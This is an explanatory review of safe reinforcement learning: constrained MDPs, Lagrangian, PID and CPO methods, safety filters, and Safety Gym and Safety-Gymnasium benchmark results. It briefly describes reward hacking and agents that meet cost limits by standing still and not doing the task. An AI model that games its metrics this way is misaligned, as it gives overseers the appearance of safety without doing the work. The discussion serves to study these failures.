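# Safe reinforcement learning since 2022: its methods, its move into robotics and control, and its bearing on general-purpose AI

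## Safe exploration as a problem in AI safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds safety requirements that the designer specifies separately from the reward and that the program must meet during training, in use, or both. Safe exploration is the problem of meeting such requirements during training, when the program needs to try new behaviour in order to learn, without causing unacceptable harm.

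### Learning by trial and error

Take a robot arm in a factory that has to learn to assemble widgets, the example in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a benchmark for safe exploration. The arm and the program that drives it are the agent. Many times a second the agent receives a state, which here means the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of the parts, and picks an action, say a torque for each motor. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. After each action comes a reward, perhaps 1 when two parts click together and 0 otherwise. One attempt at the task, from the starting position to the reset, is an episode. Over thousands or millions of episodes the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. In symbols, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest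 expected total reward

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start of training, the policy is more or less random, so a robot arm flails and could hit anyone standing nearby. A penalty for hitting people doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm learns from the penalty only after the arm has hit someone. The danger continues later in training. Many algorithms still choose a random action some small fraction of the time, since an agent that only repeats the best behaviour it has found so far will never find anything better.

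Exploration can involve a lot of unsafe behaviour. In a driving task that counted grass as unsafe, the algorithm DrQ-v2 spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best score, according to *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). It was trained to maximize the driving score rather than the time spent off the grass, and its final policy still strayed onto it. Such behaviour doesn't matter in a simulator. OpenAI acknowledged that a factory arm can simply be fenced off, but argued that systems working under a wider range of conditions won't always allow such a simple solution.

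### A named problem and its first test

Safe exploration became a named problem of AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which tried to move the discussion of AI accidents away from speculation about superintelligence and towards experiments that people could run at the time. Three of the five problems it lists concern the objective. An agent may do damage that its objective ignores (side effects), exploit a loophole in its reward (reward hacking), or go wrong because good feedback is impractical to give often (scalable oversight). The other two, safe exploration and robustness to situations unlike those in training, can arise even when the designer has specified the right objective. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try touching an electrical outlet with a wet mop.

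Common exploration rules pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, so they do nothing to avoid danger. Amodei and colleagues argued that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may get into deeper trouble than one that acts at random. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid dangerous actions, just as a person can learn about tigers from a book instead of buying one. Engineers already used such knowledge in simple cases. For example, they could program a learning helicopter to switch to a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but an agent running a power grid doesn't meet those conditions.

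The paper also proposed a set of toy environments with dangers that a careful agent could foresee. The following year, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published such a set in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Its small worlds, each no larger than ten cells by ten, covered eight safety problems. In the single environment for safe exploration, a robot on an island has to reach a goal cell worth 50 points. It loses a point for every step and breaks if it enters the water, which ends the episode. The agent also receives its distance from the nearest water cell, and the designers required that this distance stay above zero even during learning.

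Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, each trained on the island for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first. Neither algorithm could treat the distance to the water as a constraint, so the experiment showed only how ordinary RL behaves by default and did not test a safety method.

In the same paper, Leike and colleagues classed safe exploration as a robustness problem, one where the reward already measures what the designer wants, so an agent earns more reward by solving it. An agent has no such incentive to correct a flawed reward, so they suggested that safety research should give flawed rewards higher priority. The argument has some merit, but it applies to the finished agent, and a hundred robots may be lost before a policy learns to earn more by avoiding water. The gridworlds are still in use, and *Reward Hacking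 in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them as text to large language models.

### A cost apart from the reward

The obvious way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward, but the right penalty is hard to set in advance. Suppose a self-driving taxi earns 10 points per trip. If it drives carefully, it completes 10 trips a day without a collision and earns 100 points. If it drives recklessly, it completes 14 trips and has two collisions. With a penalty of 15 points per collision, reckless driving earns more, at 140 − 30 = 110 points. The penalty has to exceed 20 points before careful driving earns more, and nobody can calculate that threshold before training because nobody yet knows how many trips and collisions each style of driving will produce. If the penalty is far too high, the agent may learn not to drive at all.

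Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, made this case against fixed penalties and proposed a different standard, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of RL, with states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The CMDP adds a second signal, the cost $c$, which records unsafe events, and a limit $d$ that the designer chooses:

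$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each kind of danger can have its own cost and limit. For a self-driving taxi, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for collisions during training until the car meets that rate. Critics doubt that the CMDP does much for alignment because somebody still has to write the cost function, but it does spare the designer from guessing how to weigh trips against collisions.

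### How strong a requirement

The limit in a CMDP applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy can meet it while incurring a very high cost in some episodes. Suppose the robot arm incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends inside a zone reserved for people, and the limit is 25 per episode, without discounting. If the arm stays out of the zone in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps there in the other, its average cost is 250 / 10 = 25, which meets the limit. A policy that spends 25 steps in the zone in every episode also meets it.

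A stricter requirement limits the probability of failure:

$$\Pr\big(\text{the arm enters the zone at any time in an episode}\big) \le \delta.$$

If the ten episodes are typical, the arm with the one terrible episode fails in 10% of episodes, so it meets the limit with $\delta = 0.1$ but not with $\delta = 0.05$. The arm that intrudes every time fails under both. This kind of limit counts failed episodes and ignores how bad they are, so an episode with one step in the zone counts as much as an episode with 250. The strictest requirement is that no violation happen at any step, $c(s_t,a_t) = 0$ for every $t$, and both arms fail it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks these requirements as three levels of safety and puts the average limit in the lowest, where the system merely "encourages" safe behaviour.

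The requirements do connect. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work through the relations among seven versions, and the most useful one fits on a line. The chance that at least one step in an episode is unsafe can't exceed the sum of the chances for each step, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

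A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode can give real protection, but only if the designer sets it far below one. A limit of 0.01 guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains an unsafe step, whereas every episode could contain one under a limit of 25.

Stricter safety requirements usually reduce reward, and how strict they should be depends on the machine. A robot vacuum cleaner can be allowed to bump into things now and then, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter*. For a car, even a tiny permitted failure rate is a problem, because the rare events that a statistical assessment misses can be the ones that kill people. Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee of no violations at all is less demanding than it may sound, because it is always conditional. It covers only a specified kind of failure under specified operating conditions, such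 as the terrain, the weather or the behaviour of nearby agents.

### Safe during training, or only afterwards

None of these formulas specifies when the requirement has to hold. A policy can satisfy its cost limit at the end of training even if it violated the limit throughout training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) states the stricter requirement as $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for every episode $n = 1, \dots, N$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy in use in episode $n$. Under this requirement, a policy may perform poorly in early episodes but must still stay within the cost limit.

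Most of the popular algorithms don't promise safety during training. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, methods that limit cumulative cost usually aim for safety once learning has converged, while methods that limit the cost at each step typically try to guarantee it during training too. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark that scores violations during training separately, an algorithm called P3O learned faster than both of the Lagrangian methods it was compared with on five of eight tasks. Lagrangian methods raise the penalty on cost while the limit is exceeded and lower it otherwise. On one task, which involves a simulated humanoid, P3O also exceeded its cost budget during training, by an average of more than the entire budget, which an evaluation of only the final policies would have missed.

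Whether safe exploration matters depends on where training happens. If it all happens in a simulator or on data already collected, exploration harms nobody, and only the finished policy has to be safe. Ray and colleagues expected that simulators would prove inadequate for complex settings, especially those where AI systems interact with people, and that training would move into the real world as a result. The case for treating safe exploration as a separate problem depends heavily on that forecast.

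### Changing the policy, or filtering it

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides safe RL methods into two families according to where they introduce safety. One family changes what the policy learns. It includes Lagrangian methods and all others that build the cost limit into the training objective. These methods make the policy safer overall but do not guarantee safety at any particular moment of use, a limitation that *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) attributes to training-time methods generally.

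The other family leaves the policy alone and places a safety filter between it and the world. The filter runs in a loop:

1. Proposal: the policy looks at the current state and proposes an action.
2. Check: the filter works out whether the system could still stay safe after that action.
3. Correction: if it could, the action passes unchanged. If not, the filter replaces it with a safe one, as close to the proposal as possible or taken from a fallback such as full braking.
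4. Action: the system carries out the result, the state changes, and the loop starts again.

The check has to look ahead because a state can be free of accidents and still make one unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no action can save. The filter must therefore keep the car inside a safe set, a set of safe states that it can always remain in with suitable actions. This set is smaller than the set of states where nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 20 metres per second. It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the policy proposes to hold its speed for another half second, the filter allows it, because 30 metres would remain. Half a second later, the same proposal would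 leave only 20 metres, so the filter brakes instead and the car stops 5 metres short of the wall.

Filters like this already save lives. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system works the same way whether a human or a learned policy is flying, because it depends on the state of the aircraft and not on how the action was chosen.

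That independence makes filters attractive for learning, because an ordinary algorithm can explore freely behind one. Wendl and colleagues apply a version of this idea to a cost budget. Before each action, their method adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and a cautious older policy then took over. If the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred 10, it can take an action with an estimate of 12, but if the estimate is 16, the cautious policy takes over immediately. They prove that, with high probability, the method stays within the budget in every episode, and they tested it in simulation and on real hardware.

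The proof assumes a cautious policy that is already safe, and some assumption of this sort is hard to avoid. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) observes that a filter needs a model of how the system moves, a safe set worked out beforehand, or an outside supervisor. The helicopter's climbing manoeuvre was such a filter, and the 2016 worry about dangers nobody has listed still applies to the more refined filters that followed. A filter can also be too cautious, since a robot that it never allows to move is safe but useless.

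After 2022, AI safety research turned largely to language models. Constrained learning is now covered in surveys such as *Physical AI* (2026), which is about AI systems that act in the physical world. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to generative AI, where they would correct a chatbot's dangerous advice before the user follows it. How useful work on safe exploration is for general-purpose AI, the language models and agents that handle many kinds of task, depends much on whether anyone can define a cost function or a safe set for such a system.

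## How Safety Gym measured safe exploration

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, is a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent has to earn reward while keeping its cost under a limit. OpenAI used it to compare two ways of solving a constrained Markov decision process. Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty on cost during training, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. CPO had looked like the better choice in 2017, but Lagrangian methods did better on Safety Gym.

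### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method folds the cost limit into a single objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi_\theta) - d\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy's neural network, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost, and $J_r$, $J_c$ and $d$ are the expected reward, the expected cost and the limit, as before. The inner minimum enforces the limit. If a policy's expected cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers the objective without bound. If the expected cost is below $d$, the minimum lies at $\lambda = 0$ and the objective is just the expected reward. The best policy under this objective is therefore the one with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit.

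In practice, training alternates between the two variables. The algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes and adjusts it to earn more reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Then it changes the penalty in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40, the step size $\eta$ is 0.05 and the penalty $\lambda$ is 1. The new penalty is 1 + 0.05 × (40 − 25) = 1.75. If the cost later drops to 15, the same rule lowers the penalty by 0.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price for violating the constraint.

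*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the difficulty of using fixed penalties to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to run in a circle. The ant ran up massive costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

A Lagrangian method can use almost any standard algorithm for the policy step. Safety Gym used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which explicitly limits how far one update may change the policy, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets a similar effect with simpler calculations. The constrained versions are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

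### Why the cost oscillates

The update rule makes the penalty react late. Suppose the measured cost over four updates is 40, 35, 25 and 15. Starting from 1, the penalty goes to 1.75, 2.25, 2.25 and 1.75. By the third update the cost has already fallen to the limit of 25, but the penalty is at its peak, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious than it needs to be. The penalty falls only once the cost is below the limit. Once it is low enough for the policy to pursue reward again, it is too low to stop the cost from shooting back over the limit.

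Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The penalty is a running sum of past violations, a method engineers call integral control. A badly tuned integral controller produces these oscillations, with the penalty trailing the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Existing proofs that Lagrangian methods converge don't help here because they rely on the penalty changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

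Engineers usually deal with this by adding two more terms, which gives a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations (never less than zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each $K$ sets the strength of its term. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method. The table applies both rules to the four costs above. Both use $K_I = 0.05$, and the last column also uses $K_P = 0.1$.

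| Measured cost | Penalty, integral term only | Penalty with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 35 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The proportional term makes the penalty high while the violation is large and brings it down as the violation shrinks. (In real training the costs would differ too, since they respond to the penalty.)

There is a neat mathematical reason why this works. For a simplified version of the problem, in which training runs continuously and the constraint has to hold exactly, Stooke and colleagues showed that the policy's parameters $x$ move like a weight on a spring:

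$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0.$$

The function $g(x)$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ is the step size of the penalty. The matrix in the bracket acts as friction. Its first part, $A$, comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions and may be too weak to stop the swinging. The second part comes from the proportional term, with strength $\beta$, and is never negative, so it can only add friction. The controller's derivative term raises the penalty whenever the cost is climbing, even below the limit, so it can act before a violation occurs.

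The experiments supported this. On Safety Gym tasks with a four-legged robot, the proportional term steadied the cost over a wide range of step sizes while returns stayed fairly high. Without that term, a large enough step size for the penalty also removed the oscillations, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the policy earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues also addressed the effect of reward scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the right penalty grows tenfold too, and the old settings no longer work. They rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Training on a simple navigation task then looked nearly the same with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

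PID control damps the oscillation but still has to be tuned, and it did less well in later tests. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only the strength of the derivative term, and the violation rate on a box-pushing task ranged from about 51% to 99.8%. On a button-pressing task, the rate was above 99% at every setting reported. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints at once and found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs reasonably stable near their limits.

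Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, left the slow penalty in place and added a correction that switches on only during a violation. The effective penalty becomes roughly

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ now sets what fraction of the violation one step should remove. If a small change in the policy alters the cost a lot, the correction is small, which avoids overshooting. If the cost barely responds, the correction is large.

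### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method mostly responds to violations that have already happened. Achiam, Held and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the limit, which means predicting what a new policy will cost before anyone runs it. The only data available come from the current policy, though, and they are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. CPO therefore looks only at policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood known as the trust region:

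$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward that action $a$ brings in state $s$ compared with the current policy's average, and $A_c$ is the same for cost. In both expectations, the current policy generates the states and the candidate policy chooses the actions. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\delta$ is its upper limit. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, CPO picks the nearby policy with the largest predicted gain in reward among those predicted to add no more than 5 to the cost. CPO recalculates the penalty at each update, so it avoids the lag that can occur when a Lagrangian method carries its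 old penalty forward.

The prediction contains an error, because the new policy will visit different states from the old one. Achiam and colleagues proved that the error has a ceiling:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that is largest. This is the basis for describing CPO as having a guarantee of near-constraint satisfaction. With common settings, however, the guarantee is very weak. Take $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The permitted excess is then about 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$, so even an $\epsilon_c$ of 0.1 allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in the first place, and the bound rules out nothing.

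A stricter update has a full guarantee if the starting policy is safe. It subtracts a margin for the worst-case error, but when the discount factor is close to 1, the margin is so large that the policy would barely change. CPO gives up that guarantee to take larger steps.

Running CPO on a neural network takes further approximations. It replaces the reward and cost predictions with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, all estimated from a finite batch of episodes. It solves this simplified problem, then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If it can't find a nearby policy that meets the limit, it ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues knew that some errors would remain, so in most of their experiments they added a safety margin they called cost shaping. They trained a model to estimate the chance of entering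 an unsafe state soon and added that estimate to the cost.

The tests were fairly simple. In one, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly at it for the simplest robot. The Lagrangian method, which used the same kind of trust-region updates, usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. When the simulated ant learned to run, after about 350 updates, its cost jumped because the penalty couldn't rise fast enough. On this evidence, CPO was clearly the safer way to learn.

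### The tasks and the three metrics

Safety Gym was a harder test. It has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Each of the three robots faces three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Each combination of robot and task comes at two levels of clutter, for a total of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 constrained environments. Nine more environments have no dangers and are used to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all.

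The clutter comes in five kinds:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter. They don't physically block it.
- Vases are fragile objects that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles.
- Buttons are dangerous when they are the wrong ones to press.
- Gremlins are objects that move around, so the robot has to get out of their way.

The robot senses its surroundings through a coarse imitation of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't just memorize a safe route.

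An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Every step with an unsafe contact of any kind costs 1, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 per episode, or 2.5% of steps. They measured three things:

- the average return, meaning total reward per episode;
- the average cost per episode;
- the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

Cost rate is the metric most closely tied to safe exploration. An algorithm that causes a thousand collisions before it learns to drive well gets a worse cost rate than one that causes a hundred over the same number of steps, even if the finished policies are equally good. Ray and colleagues could have counted only cost above the limit, but they argued that every unsafe event matters. They acknowledged that a run in which cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a bad start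 has little effect on the rate of a very long run.

Safety Gym ranked any agent that broke the limit below any agent that met it, however much reward it earned. Of two agents that met the limit after equal training, one ranked higher if it had a higher return or a lower cost rate and did no worse on the other measure.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. They divided each score by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. A return of 0.5 means half of what PPO earned, and a violation of 0.5 means that the policy exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO did. Averaged over the 18 environments, the results were:

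| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (ignores cost) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98% of the excess cost. CPO removed only about 41%, and its violation with Doggo was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's. CPO earned far more reward, but under the ranking rule, reward doesn't count if the policy breaks the limit. OpenAI announced that the result overturned "a previous result in the field".

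Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's poor results to its approximation errors, which they thought mattered more in these environments than in the easier ones of 2017. That is plausible, but they didn't isolate the cause. They also tuned every algorithm by hand and left out the cost shaping, which had almost entirely made up for those errors in the 2017 experiments. Some of CPO's poor performance may come from the lack of that safety margin.

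Still, bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation, because Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a joint first author of the Safety Gym paper. According to the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO, and that led to the work on PID Lagrangian methods.

### What the low returns mean

Part of the large gap between a return of 0.24 and PPO's 1.0 is unavoidable, because PPO drove straight through hazards that a safe robot has to go around. Avoiding hazards should therefore lower the return more in crowded environments, and TRPO-Lagrangian's score did fall from 0.509 at the lower level of clutter to 0.153 at the higher one.

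Ordinary PPO taught the Doggo robot to walk and reach its goals. Across all six Doggo environments, however, PPO-Lagrangian earned an average return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.054. The policies trained with these two methods had low costs because they had not learned to do the task.

A clumsy robot bumps into things whenever it moves, so the penalty climbs and staying put becomes the best available policy. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, point out that robots in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, start each episode clear of obstacles, so one that stands still meets any limit. Some algorithms do this. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one called CUP, which kept its violation score minimal by remaining stationary. A low violation score therefore means little without the return.

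### Learning about danger by running into it

Safety Gym doesn't test whether an agent can learn to avoid a danger without experiencing it, although OpenAI introduced the benchmark hoping that self-driving cars could one day learn to avoid accidents this way. None of the algorithms in its first comparison could have done so, because they learn about a danger only by experiencing it.

If a Point robot stays exactly at the limit of 25 throughout training, its cost rate is 25 / 1,000 = 0.025, which means 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training. At the same rate, Doggo would take 2.5 million unsafe steps over its 100 million. Either run would be successful by the benchmark's standard, but that many unsafe steps would be unacceptable from a physical robot working near people.

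Ray and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithms they tested need a continuing supply of unsafe experience to learn from, because they discard each batch after using it. They suggested algorithms that store past experience or learn a model of the environment, which could learn more from each mistake.

Mistakes in Safety Gym also have very mild consequences. Entering a hazard counts as one violation and the robot carries on, whereas the robot in DeepMind's island gridworld broke when it entered the water. The simulator counts brushing against a vase the same as colliding with a gremlin. An agent is allowed 25 such contacts per episode, so the benchmark measures how well an algorithm keeps minor accidents within a limit. It is a poor test of whether an algorithm can avoid an accident that must never happen.

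### Newer algorithms on the same tasks

The 2019 scores are now out of date, at least for the easier tasks. Huang and colleagues followed the suggestion to learn a model. Their algorithm, SafeDreamer, trains a world model, which is a neural network that predicts future observations, rewards and costs. In one version, the agent uses the world model to predict the results of hundreds of 15-step action sequences before it moves. It favours those whose predicted cost is under the limit and refines the ones with the most predicted reward. Another version runs faster because it trains a policy on experience generated by the world model.

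Huang and colleagues tested these on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks using only camera images, with 2 million training steps and a cost limit of 2 instead of 25. The version trained on imagined experience earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm with a world model, at 94.3% lower cost. The final policies had almost no cost. On the easier goal and pushing tasks for Point, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, a similar algorithm that ignores cost. Safety required giving up very little reward on those two tasks, which suggests that much of the gap in 2019 came from algorithms that had failed to learn. But SafeDreamer's world model still learns about cost from recorded experience, so the agent has to run into some things before it can learn to avoid them.

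Other recent results are good for reaching goals but poor for pressing buttons. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for two new algorithms after 3 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. On Point's goal task, the first earned an average return of 18.1 at a cost of 23.3, while the second earned 17.7 but broke the limit with a cost of 30.3. Neither learned to press buttons safely with Car, where the first had a return of −1.6 at a cost of 4.0 and the second had a return of 0.8 at a cost of 58.8.

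Researchers also still use the old algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline that met every cost limit at the two harder levels of *CRAX*, a newer suite of tasks. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) includes CPO in its comparison of algorithms. It rebuilt Safety Gym's goal tasks to run many copies at once and kept the cost limit of 25. *SHAPO* (2026) still reports cost rate and tests its method on top of both CPO and PID Lagrangian control.

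Scores have become difficult to compare across papers because researchers use different cost limits. SafeDreamer used 2, *SHAPO* used 10, and *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* used 40. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the only sensible limit for a catastrophic failure is zero, and show how CPO can fail at that limit. In one example, a corridor leads to a room with a reward and a dangerous switch. The best policy is to enter the room and leave the switch alone. An agent that sometimes presses the switch can cut its cost by entering the room less often. CPO's cost-reducing steps push the agent to do this, so it may never learn to enter the room without pressing the switch.

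Wagner and colleagues designed their algorithm to require only part of the possible cost reduction at each update, which leaves room for learning the better behaviour. But they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and they leave safe exploration out of scope.

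## Who maintains the benchmarks now

Much of the recent work on Safety Gym's tasks uses Safety-Gymnasium, a rebuilt version from Peking University, because OpenAI had stopped updating the original and it had become hard to install. These problems began before AI safety research turned to language models. Safety-Gymnasium is now becoming outdated too, and its developers work mostly on language models.

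### The decline of Safety Gym

OpenAI created Safety Gym's GitHub repository on 21 November 2019. The benchmark simulates its robots with the physics engine MuJoCo, and running it requires a working installation of mujoco-py, OpenAI's Python interface to MuJoCo.

That was difficult from the start. On 25 December 2019, about a month after the release, a user reported that the installation failed because mujoco-py would not build. That report and a similar one from December 2021 were still open in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Issues*, the repository's list of reported faults. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, identify mujoco-py's dependence on specific versions of GCC, a compiler, as one cause. The last release of mujoco-py came on 19 November 2021, according to *mujoco-py*, the security company Snyk's record of the package.

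OpenAI didn't maintain the algorithms either. It had published the code for its 2019 comparison as a separate package, Safety Starter Agents. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this package was never updated and needs TensorFlow 1, a machine-learning library that has been obsolete for years.

Safety Gym's front page now carries the notice "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)". The notice is undated, but according to a record from early 2024, the repository last changed on 2 April 2023, so OpenAI had almost certainly posted the notice by then, and possibly years earlier.

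When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, mujoco-py had gone a year without a release, and the first installation fault had been open for almost three years. The field's turn to language models therefore can't have started the decay, though it may help explain why nobody at OpenAI came back to repair the benchmark. OpenAI turned to language models earlier than most, with GPT-3 in 2020, so its own change of priorities could be part of the cause. But the fault had been open since the first month, so it seems more likely that the code was simply left alone after publication, as research code usually is.

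### Safety-Gymnasium

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University also began building safe RL software before ChatGPT's release. It created the repository for SafePO, a library of algorithms, on 5 June 2022 and the one for OmniSafe, a larger framework, on 19 November 2022, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / Safe-Policy-Optimization* and *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe*. Safety-Gymnasium followed on 27 January 2023, and the group presented it that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

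Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's three robots, its three tasks and most of its obstacles. Its main repair was to replace mujoco-py with a direct connection to MuJoCo, so users can install the benchmark with a single command. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which used to shake too much, and made the simulator render camera images twice as fast on a CPU.

Safety-Gymnasium also made a smaller change to how the cost is reported. In Safety Gym, the simulator returned the reward after each step but put the cost in a dictionary of extra information, which ordinary algorithms don't use. Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost as a separate output alongside the reward, according to *safety-gymnasium*, a page on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source code. The interface now matches the constrained Markov decision process, in which reward and cost are separate signals.

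The additions are larger than the repairs:

- Two more robots, a racing car and a four-legged ant, can do the navigation tasks.
- In the velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for running fast but has to obey a speed limit.
- In the circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving along a circle, parts of which lie outside the walls of the safe area.
- Vision tasks give the agent only camera images, with or without depth. Later releases added buildings and Formula One tracks.
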